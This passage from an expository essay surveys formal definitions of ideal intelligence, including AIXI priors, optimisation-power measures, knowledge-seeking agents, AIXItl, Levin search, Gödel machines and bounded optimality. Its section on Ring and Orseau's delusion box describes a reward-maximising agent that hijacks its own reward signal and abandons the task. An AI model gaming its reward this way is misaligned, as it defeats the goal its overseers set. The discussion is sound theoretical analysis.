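A definition of the greatest mind needs a rule that excludes these machines, even if nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but such a rule is hard to find. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, which would exclude machines with a great deal of special machinery. But a designer can reduce the number of states by using more symbols, so one would also have to decide how to count symbols.

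Müller tried to derive the natural machines mathematically in 2010. A compiler is a program that lets one machine run another machine's programs, and the shorter it is, the easier the second machine is to simulate. Müller used compiler lengths to set the probability that one machine simulates another, then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that further rounds of simulation would leave unchanged. Machines that others simulate easily would have had high probabilities, and bizarre machines would have had low ones. But Leike and Hutter report that no stationary distribution exists.

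A simpler rule is to pick an ordinary machine U and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their two bad machines.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

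Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can simulate itself. The rule works fairly well against the indifference prior, since an agent that lives for 1,000 rounds needs a machine on which U's programs may be up to 1,000 bits longer. It works badly against the dogmatic prior, because the last entry is only 7 bits if ε is 0.01, and the compiler in the other direction is also short if π is a simple policy, such as doing nothing. A limit strict enough to exclude the machine that produces this prior would probably also exclude many ordinary ones. Leike and Hutter add that the rule doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose U.

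Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. He defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen had objected that someone could make almost anything look simple by constructing a reference machine full of useless information. Özkural answers that, in a physical measure, the useless information would take up space and make the machine larger.

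The same reasoning might help against the dogmatic prior. A physical version of ν would have to contain everything needed to imitate an ordinary world, plus a device that detects disobedience, so it should be larger than the ordinary world and have less weight. Özkural doesn't prove this, and his theory covers messages rather than environments that respond to actions.

His proposal also leaves some choices open. The weight of a machine falls exponentially with its volume, and someone has to set the rate. Özkural suggests 1 as the unbiased value but adds that there may be physical reasons for a smaller one. He also offers several alternatives to volume, including energy. The main drawback, which he acknowledges, is that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible and contains no prior knowledge about any particular problem. Solomonoff had considered an objective machine and rejected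 it for this reason. Özkural would give the predictor a memory bank of relevant information, but someone then has to choose its contents.

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects the search for a natural machine. He argues that software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so a claim about a program's intelligence has no objective meaning unless it refers to the interpreter. He calls the belief in intelligent software "computational dualism", after Descartes's division of a person into mind and body. On this view, Leike and Hutter's results stem from the mistake of treating the agent as separate from the world.

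Bennett instead describes a mind as part of its environment. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on outputs. Several policies may fit the examples seen so far, and Bennett recommends the weakest, the one that rules out the least. If the examples were 2, 4 and 6, "even numbers" would be weaker than "even numbers below 10". He cites proofs that the weakest policy that fits is the most likely to be correct for a wider task. His upper limit on intelligence is a system that always chooses such a policy and describes the world in a vocabulary that allows the weakest policies. He accepts that no real system can reach this limit, because a real system's vocabulary must be finite.

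These proofs assume that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that any other would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weights are also a prior, and they depend on what counts as a single task. If one person treats "raining" as a single state of the world and another distinguishes light rain from heavy rain, they will count different numbers of tasks and spread the probability differently. Bennett therefore avoids choosing a machine but still has to choose a set of states.

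### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even with a natural machine to determine which environments are simple, one would still need a reason to give them more weight. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where elementary particles make up galaxies and organic molecules make up mammals.

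Dominitz and Manski also object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. Kolmogorov complexity makes the term precise once someone has chosen a machine, but what counts as simple then varies with the machine, much as it varies between people. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity matters when comparing how much computation different algorithms need. That is a reason to prefer simple methods, but it doesn't show that the world is simple.

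Legg and Hutter might answer that some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments have to share a finite amount of weight. Hibbard accepts this but finds it awkward in a test of intelligence. It makes sense to prefer short programs in Solomonoff induction, where they are candidate explanations of the data. But the Legg–Hutter score uses programs as test problems, and longer programs can be harder problems, which arguably should count for more.

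Hibbard himself proposes using only environments whose programs, in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, fall between a minimum and a maximum length. The class is then finite, so complex environments can have at least as much weight as simple ones. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score, and the numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. But someone has to choose the language and both limits, and Hibbard says that such choices ultimately rest on intuitions people have developed by using their minds in the physical world.

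Dominitz and Manski think that intelligence lies mainly in deciding which possibilities to take seriously. An intelligent decision-maker neither assumes more than the evidence supports nor ignores credible information. If they are right, having a good prior is part of being intelligent, and a definition that supplies the prior removes some of the work an intelligent mind would otherwise have to do. But they admit that this view moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to words like "credible" and "realistic".

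Genewein and colleagues note that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, although many people consider it irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem. The argument from invariance is sound for predictors that receive unlimited data, but the dogmatic prior shows that a fixed difference between two machines can affect an agent's behaviour forever.

As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Data can cure a particular dogma, because a single recorded departure from π that didn't lead to hell lets the agent rule out ν completely. But for any finite record, there is another universal prior that fits all of it and under which departing from π risks hell only after the record ends. Training data can therefore make a given agent much better, but no finite amount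 of it removes the need to choose a prior.

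## Optimisation power and the goal it presupposes

The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's results over all computable environments, so it needs a prior over them. One could instead take a single result and ask how unlikely it would have been without the agent. Yudkowsky (2008) quantified this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

### How small a target the agent hit

Yudkowsky's measure requires the agent's preference ranking of the possible outcomes, and a way of saying how large a share of the possibilities each outcome makes up. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. The calculation has three steps:

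1. Find every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved.
2. Divide the number of these outcomes by the number of all possible outcomes.
3. Take −log₂ of the result, which gives the optimisation power in bits.

Hitting a target that covers 1 outcome in 1,024 counts as 10 bits of optimisation, and hitting one that covers 1 in a million counts as about 20. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the targets are often extremely small. For example, shuffling a book's letters at random a trillion times would almost certainly never produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

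Suppose an agent controls a panel of ten switches and wants as many as possible to be on. The panel has 1,024 possible settings.

| Switches on | Settings at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The maximum is 10 bits, and every agent that turns on all ten switches ties for greatest. Other tasks have no finite maximum. If a dart lands 1/32 of the way from the centre of a round board to its edge, 1/1,024 of the board's area is at least as close to the centre, so the throw scores 10 bits. Halving the distance adds 2 bits, and a throw that hit the exact centre would score infinitely many.

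Luck can raise the score on this measure, since someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits. The measure also doesn't account for difficulty. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many peaks. The two score the same if the targets are equally small, although the second seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular kind of search to find.

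Another commenter asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success at many kinds of task and efficient use of resources, not only a large number of bits in a single domain.

### What the number depends on

The score depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose a meal can turn out burnt, plain, good or excellent. A cook who makes an excellent meal has achieved the best of four outcomes, which is worth 2 bits. If someone divides "burnt" into five degrees of burning, there are eight outcomes and the same meal is worth 3 bits. If they instead divide "excellent" into four equally good flavours, four of the seven outcomes are at least as good, and the meal is worth only 0.8 bits.

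Recounting the outcomes doesn't change which of two cooks made the better meal, because a better outcome always has fewer outcomes at or above it. But it can change comparisons between tasks. Dividing "burnt" would move the cook ahead of a gardener with 2.5 bits, who had been in the lead.

The score also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Yudkowsky describes the bits as measuring how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimising for it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, gives each outcome a default probability, which represents what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If a gardener wants a wet lawn, watering it scores 10 bits in a desert where it rains one day in 1,024, but 1 bit where it rains every other day. If a neighbour would have watered the lawn anyway, the gardener's watering scores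 0 bits.

Yudkowsky thinks that people often judge a solution against what an intelligent person would produce, without noticing that they are doing so. A solution that is obvious to a person seems probable, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He suggests this is one reason people say there has been no progress in artificial intelligence. They compare a program's answers with what any person would think of, but if they compared them with random answers, they would see a large achievement.

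Finally, the score depends on what the agent wants. With all ten switches on, an agent that wants them on scores 10 bits, and one that wants them off scores 0. An observer can't calculate the score without knowing the goal, and one who may choose any goal can give any outcome a high score. For example, any sequence of thirty coin tosses would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence.

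Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the total description of what happened. Describing a random-looking sequence of 30 coin tosses takes about 30 bits, and adding that a mind wanted that sequence doesn't shorten the description. A goal is a useful explanation when it helps an observer predict further events that they couldn't predict otherwise. Even then, a simpler explanation may be enough. For example, an observer can describe a coin as always landing heads without attributing a goal to it.

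A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. As a commenter pointed out, if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work, even though the probability of getting it by chance was only 1 in 1,024. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system pursues from how far it can be seen as pursuing any goal. It describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that addresses both questions with a universal prior over goals and calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

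### Kosoy's comparison with random policies

Yudkowsky suggested that one could reduce the role of luck by measuring how unusually good a plan is instead of how unusually good its result is. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, give a definition of this kind. Let U(π) be the utility that policy π can expect, given a goal and a prior over environments. The agent's score is

g = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(agent)]

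where π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline. (Kosoy and Appel use losses to be minimised, which comes to the same thing.) They suggest a simplicity prior for the baseline, so that policies with short programs are more likely to be drawn.

Suppose that the baseline contained only four policies, and that an agent might have either of two goals.

| Policy | Chance of being drawn | Expected utility, hard goal | Expected utility, easy goal |
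|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| X | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Y | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Z | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the hard goal, an agent that expects 0.6 scores 2 bits, because Y and Z do at least as well and together have a 1/4 chance of being drawn. Agents that expect 0.7 and 0.9 both score 3 bits, because only Z does at least as well as either. An agent that expects 0.95 scores infinitely many bits, because no policy in the baseline does as well.

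Suppose the most any agent can expect on the easy goal is 0.9. A randomly drawn policy has a 7/8 chance of achieving this, so even a perfect agent scores only 0.19 bits. If every policy fully achieved a goal, all agents would score 0. A low score may therefore be due to an easy goal rather than a weak agent.

The maximum also depends on the goal. In a baseline of all computable policies, a policy whose shortest program has 40 bits is drawn with probability at least 2⁻⁴⁰, so it cannot score more than 40 bits. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some computable policy is the best, and the length of its shortest program limits the score of every agent with that goal. If rewards never stop counting, computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward without equalling it. Their scores then have no upper limit, and AIXI's is infinite. Kosoy and Appel's version instead treats the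 agent as a program inside the world. They see no obvious way to define an agent with an infinite score there, and expect only that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores exist.

For a fixed goal and prior, an agent with a higher expected utility never gets a lower score. The measure therefore adds a unit, the bit, to the ranking by expected utility. Changing the baseline can change the number of bits but can't put a worse agent ahead of a better one. The order of two agents can still reverse if the prior over environments changes, for the same reasons as with the Legg–Hutter score.

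### One best agent for each goal

The agent that is best at turning the ten switches on is the worst at keeping them off. More generally, Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) notes that, for any policy, one can invent a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, which makes the policy optimal under any prior. For instance, an agent that does nothing forever is the best possible agent for the goal of doing nothing forever.

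If we ranked one policy at least as high as another only when it did at least as well for every goal, any two policies that behave differently would each do better than the other for some goal. Every policy would then be maximal and none would be greatest, which resembles Leike and Hutter's theorem about environments.

Some preferences have no best outcome. Hibbard points out that preferences must be complete and transitive for an agent to choose a most preferred outcome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will always prefer another drink to the one they have, so no agent could be best at serving them.

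*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure that discourages contrived goals by penalising their complexity. For each pair of a goal and a prior that might explain a policy, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The policy's score is the highest result across all pairs.

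If a policy has a 500-bit program, and the goal of following it exactly also takes about 500 bits to describe, explaining the policy by that goal scores roughly 0. A chess program scores at least 4,700 if its goal and prior take 300 bits to describe and no program shorter than 5,000 bits wins as often. Changing the reference machine changes the scores by at most a fixed amount, which is a clear improvement on the Legg–Hutter score.

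AIXI's score on this measure is infinite. Leike and Hutter describe another agent, which they call AIXI's twin sister, that tries to get as little reward as possible. Its goal takes only a few more bits to describe than AIXI's, so its score is infinite too. The measure doesn't require choosing a goal in advance, but it gives the same top score to agents with opposite goals.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that some very capable agents may score low, because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. For example, a program that plays chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation might be only 1,000 bits long. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own program, so this program would score about 1,000 bits at most.

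### Taking the goal from the environment

Legg and Hutter avoid writing a goal into the agent by letting the environment send rewards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that this is still a choice of goal, and a very restrictive one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) addresses the separate question of whether rewards can express every goal. It sets out to specify exactly which conditions a goal must meet for a sum of rewards to represent it.

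A more serious difficulty arises if the agent can alter its own input. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an imaginary device called a delusion box, which stands between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can program the box to change observations and rewards before they arrive.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 each round for solving puzzles. Programming the box takes one round with no reward, after which the box delivers a reward of 1 every round. At γ = 0.95, solving puzzles has a value of 0.6 and using the box has a value of 0.95. A reward-maximising agent that knows this will use the box and never solve another puzzle. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for its claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward, and concludes that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks.

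This isn't a failure under the Legg–Hutter score, which measures the reward the agent receives. By that standard, the agent with the box is more intelligent than the one that keeps solving puzzles. Anyone who finds this absurd must have a different goal in mind, such as solving the puzzles, and must specify it.

One remedy is to define the goal in terms of the world instead of the signal. An agent rewarded for a high thermometer reading can warm the room or hold a match under the thermometer. Hibbard argues that model-based utility functions avoid this kind of self-delusion. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the environment and calculates utility from the state of the model. In an accurate model, the match changes the reading but leaves the room cold, so the agent gains no utility from using it.

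This remedy requires someone to specify which feature of the model matters, a choice the reward signal was supposed to avoid. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that cares about how many people have malaria, a number it never observes directly. One can restate this goal in terms of observations by calculating the expected number of cases given what the agent has seen, but this requires a prior that connects observations to the world, and it averages over different possible worlds. The essay adds that agents with different senses have no natural prior in common, so it is hard to say whether two of them have the same goal.

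### Supplying any utility function

AIXI can also maximise a utility function over histories instead of rewards. For example, the function could assign high utility to histories that contain proofs of many theorems, whether or not anyone rewarded the agent for them. Mennen (2012) proposed an early version in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes the idea rigorous for all continuous utility functions.

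Such a generalisation has to deal with missing probability, which arises, as in Solomonoff's predictor, because some programs eventually stop producing output. Researchers usually interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. On this view, the utility function must also assign a value to a history that ends after 3 rounds, or after 3,000.

The paper argues that it is equally natural to interpret missing probability as ignorance: some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, but the agent may live on. Many probability distributions then agree with everything the hypotheses do predict but divide the missing probability differently. One option is to judge each policy by the distribution that is worst for it. This worst-case value is called a Choquet integral.

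The paper's "perilous" environment shows how much the interpretation can matter. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward's weight is 1/2 in the first round and halves each round after that.

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
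| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If missing probability means death, the agent that always takes action 2 has a 1/2 chance of getting the first reward, a 1/4 chance of getting the second, and so on. Its value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3, so the cautious policy is better. If missing probability means ignorance, the agent still gets at least 1, the smallest reward in this environment, at each step after the predictions stop. Counting that minimum adds another 2/3, which makes the reckless policy better.

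The death interpretation also makes the ranking depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward in this example makes the cautious policy worth 0 and the reckless one 1/3, so the order reverses. In a world without death, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change the ranking. If all rewards are negative, death can even look attractive, because it ends the losses. The paper cites work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

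The two interpretations give the same values if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because surviving with the worst possible rewards is then worth the same as death. Other goals require a choice between the interpretations. The paper finds no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. It prefers the ignorance interpretation partly because a program can approximate the worst-case value from below under conditions where it can't do this for the death interpretation's value. But it also says that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggests looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability instead.

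Separating the goal from the rest of the agent suggests a different candidate for the greatest mind, a method that takes any goal and returns a policy for pursuing it. For a fixed prior and a fixed treatment of missing probability, the method that returns AIXI's policy for the given goal does at least as well as every other method on every continuous goal. It is therefore a greatest method, however the goals are weighted.

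However, such a method does nothing until someone supplies a goal, and different goals turn it into agents that may work against each other. The result also relies on unlimited computation. A program of limited size might have to do worse on some goals to do better on others, and ranking such programs would require weighting the goals after all.

### Making information the goal

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents seek surprise, and need neither rewards nor a description of the world they should bring about. In the version named after Claude Shannon, an observation to which the agent gave probability p is worth −log₂ p bits. This equals the predictor's logarithmic loss, but the agent tries to increase it. A second version, the square agent, uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

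Suppose a lever either always gives 0 or always gives 1, and the agent assigns probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to these possibilities. The first pull is worth 0.92 bits on average. Later pulls are worth nothing because the agent already knows the result, so it moves on to something else. An agent that wanted reward would keep pulling the lever if the reward was high.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from a delusion box. Once it has programmed the box to show a particular picture, it can predict what it will see, so looking provides no information. To keep learning, it has to observe a world that it doesn't control.

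But an agent can be surprised without learning anything. A fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise on every toss, more than the lever ever does, even to an agent that knows the coin is fair. An agent that only wanted surprise could toss it forever. In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described a knowledge-seeking agent for random environments that values changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in, so tossing the coin has no value for it.

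Someone therefore still has to choose what counts as information. The agent's prior also matters, because it determines what the agent already believes and what it finds surprising. Gaining knowledge is itself a goal, and it can conflict with others. A knowledge-seeking agent might break a rare vase to learn how the pieces fall, so a collector who wanted the vase intact would not consider it the best possible agent.

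In *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, Özkural (2017) goes further and defines intelligence as the ability to solve prediction problems. He argues that an agent's intelligence lies in its inductive inference, and that adding up rewards and picking the largest sum merely builds constraints into the task. In the Legg–Hutter formula, he replaces the value an agent achieves with a measure of how well a machine's models fit the data from each source. One advantage is that the definition covers systems that pursue no goals of their own, such as expert systems.

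Özkural's measure still weights the sources by their complexity, so the problem of the prior remains. The measure also has to account for tasks such as finding the shortest route through 30 cities, where a mind can know every distance and still not know which route to take. Özkural replies that a search through programs can solve both these problems and prediction problems. But a search for the best route needs a criterion for comparing routes, and supplying that criterion means supplying a goal.

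## The best mind for a limited amount of computation

No computer can run AIXI, and the proof that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score doesn't provide a feasible way to find them. Real minds have limited time, memory and energy, so a more practical question is whether there is a best mind for given limits on these resources.

### How far AIXI is from a program

No choice of reference machine makes AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* with an argument like Putnam's. If a program could work out AIXI's actions, a computable environment could contain that program. Suppose this environment gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 forever once it does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects falls towards 0, and eventually below the weight of this environment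 in its prior. But the expected reward for doing something else would be at least that weight, so AIXI's behaviour would not be optimal, which contradicts its definition.

Programs can still approximate some uncomputable functions. A function is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise the agent could not guide practical research. They show that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable, for two reasons.

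One reason is that actions can tie. A program's estimates will eventually show that an action worth 0.51 is better than one worth 0.50, but if both are worth exactly 0.50, the estimates may keep changing which is ahead, and the program's choice may never settle. Either action would do, but a rule such as "go left in a tie" works only if the program can recognise a tie. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. For example, a program could keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than the margin, and its choice would eventually stop changing.

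The other reason concerns environments that may end. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in lives that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other gives 0.01 and the world then continues forever without rewards. Under this definition, the second action is better. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, even if the world ends later. Since they assume no reward is negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the total, which makes the total easier to approximate.

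With both changes, a nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable on every reference machine. The margin matters little, because it can shrink towards zero over time. But with the original definition, there is a reference machine on which even the nearly optimal version is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with the new definition and no margin is uncomputable, but leave open whether it is limit computable.

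The difficulty of computing AIXI comes mainly from its hypotheses. If an agent knew it was in a particular computable environment that never ended, a program could calculate a nearly optimal policy outright. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent with extra exploration phases. But limit computability is a weak guarantee. Hutter notes that the guesses for AIXI settle so slowly that the method has no direct practical use.

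### AIXItl

The best result Hutter could imagine was a program that takes at most t steps per round and is at least as intelligent as every other program within that limit. He warns that no such program may exist. He instead constructs AIXItl, which compares itself with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. It works as follows:

1. Before its first action, AIXItl checks every string of a chosen length to see whether it is a proof that some program never overstates its expected future reward. It keeps the programs for which it finds such a proof.
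2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each round, it runs each remaining program for up to t steps. Each program suggests an action and claims a future reward. If a program doesn't finish in time, its claim counts as 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a program could win every round by claiming an enormous reward.

Each round takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If l is 100, a program can be only about as long as 12 characters of ordinary text, but 2ˡ is already about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With t at a million, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. Checking the proofs takes even longer. The number of steps grows as 2 to the power of the proof length, multiplied by the square of that length, which is about 10³⁰⁷ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits.

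AIXItl's program is short, because its length grows only with the logarithms of the limits. But it takes about 2ˡ times as long to run as the programs it is compared with, so it isn't the best program within its own time limit.

Hutter's theorem also ranks programs by the rewards they claim rather than the rewards they get. AIXItl might therefore ignore an excellent program that chooses good actions quickly but cannot quickly justify a high claim. It may also switch programs halfway through a plan, which Hutter compares to a chess player taking over someone else's game, something players often find hard.

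### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

Levin search, named after Leonid Levin, is a method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is one example, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share 2⁻ˡ of the time, where l is the program's length in bits. It checks every answer and stops at the first correct one.

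If an l-bit program can find and check the answer in time T, Levin search takes at most 2ˡ × T. The factor 2ˡ is the same for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one, so computer scientists call the method optimal up to a constant factor. But the constant can be very large. If the program takes one second, the search can take up to 12 days for a 20-bit program, 35,000 years for a 40-bit program and 4 × 10²² years for a 100-bit program.

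Hutter's own algorithm replaces this factor with 5, at the cost of other constants. It also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. The user supplies a correct program, however slow, and the algorithm divides its time among three processes:

- A tenth of the time goes to searching for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers and finishes within a stated time limit.
- Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the current input.
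- The rest goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any program p that provably solves the problem within a time limit t(x) on input x, the algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter's estimates are

d = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program that calculates t)

c ≈ 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × (length of the proof)²

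Suppose p has 100 bits, the program for t has 50, and the proof has 1,000. Then d is about 6 × 10⁴⁶ and c is about 10³⁰⁹. The algorithm is within a factor of about 5 of the best provable program only on inputs so large that these constants are negligible. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and presents the result as a warning about the usual notation for running times, which hides such constants.

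The algorithm ignores programs that come without proofs because of Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a faster one, which is generally longer. No program can therefore rank first by speed on these problems, even if the user can wait as long as necessary.

### The Gödel machine

A constant delay that is negligible in the long run can last an agent's whole lifetime. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) uses the example of a lever that gives a reward each time an agent presses it. AIXItl would get no reward until it had finished checking proofs, while a far simpler agent could start pressing at once.

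Schmidhuber proposes the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary policy and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, any available knowledge of the environment, and a utility function that takes into account the resources that computing uses. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged. If it finds one, the machine switches.

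For example, a machine that will run for 100 years might consider spending ten of them building faster hardware. If it received no reward during that time, the new hardware would be worthwhile only if it raised the machine's yearly reward by more than about 11%. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher, because the best program for its goal would be one that could no longer improve itself.

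Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", by which he means that switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof has to cover every later rewrite, because they all remain possible if the code is left unchanged. But the theorem covers only the options open to that machine with its current searcher and axioms. Two Gödel machines that start with different code may rewrite themselves differently and perform unequally, and the theorem doesn't show that either is the best possible program.

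The Gödel machine also has to pass up any improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never finds a proof that a rewrite is useful. People adopt many improvements after testing them, without any proof, so his reply that people can't do much without a proof either seems too quick. A Gödel machine can also use test results, since its proofs can involve probabilities and observations, but its axioms must then connect those results with future performance.

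### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build the limits of the machine into the definition of the best agent. They begin with three standards of rationality that ignore these limits or handle them badly:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given its information. Working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
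- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.
- A metalevel-rational agent thinks about each decision in the most useful way. Choosing how to think also takes time, however, and is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian's alternative, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program instead of to single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better in a given environment. A designer can find such a program beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to. They assume that each machine can run only a finite number of programs, so there is always a best one, possibly tied with others.

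"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" constructs bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, illustrated with automated mail sorting. For complicated machines, finding the best program may take far more computation than running it. The paper also defines a weaker property, modelled on complexity theory, which requires good performance only in the long run. Some programs have this property whatever the deadlines are.

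Computational limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game has a fixed number of rounds and the players have unlimited computation, defecting throughout is the only stable outcome. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that mostly cooperative play can be stable if each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states.

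Bounded optimality therefore defines a best program, but only for a given machine, environment and measure of success. If the environment is a mixture of environments weighted by a prior, the earlier problems with choosing a prior return. The definition also treats the machine as fixed, which leaves out agents whose hardware the environment can change.

### Two programs that change places

Changing only the budget can change which program is best. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers). The standard program takes about 2n³ steps. Another takes c × n²·⁸¹ steps for some constant c, so it is faster once n is large enough. Hutter wrote in 2002 that nobody used the second program because c was so large that the standard one was faster at every practical size.

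Suppose c were only 10 and each program's score were the number of rows in the largest matrices it could multiply within the budget.

| Budget in steps | Standard program | Alternative program |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 790 | 700 |
| 10¹² | 7,900 | 8,200 |
| 10¹⁵ | 79,000 | 96,000 |

The scores cross at about 2 × 10¹¹ steps, so each program scores higher than the other on some budgets. Averaging the scores over budgets would again require someone to choose the weights.

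A computation budget also limits memory as well as time. For 30 cities, the better of the two travelling-salesman programs described earlier might have to keep billions of partial routes in memory. A machine without enough memory for them would have to use a slower method, however fast its processor was.

### Whether physics sets the budget

Physical limits might set the computation budget, so that nobody has to choose one. In the formulas below, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), E is energy in joules, h is Planck's constant, ħ is h ÷ 2π, c is the speed of light and R is the radius of a sphere. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre.

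| Limit | What it restricts | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Least energy to erase a bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second | E ÷ h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Lloyd | Operations per second | 4E ÷ h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored in a sphere | 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram in one litre |

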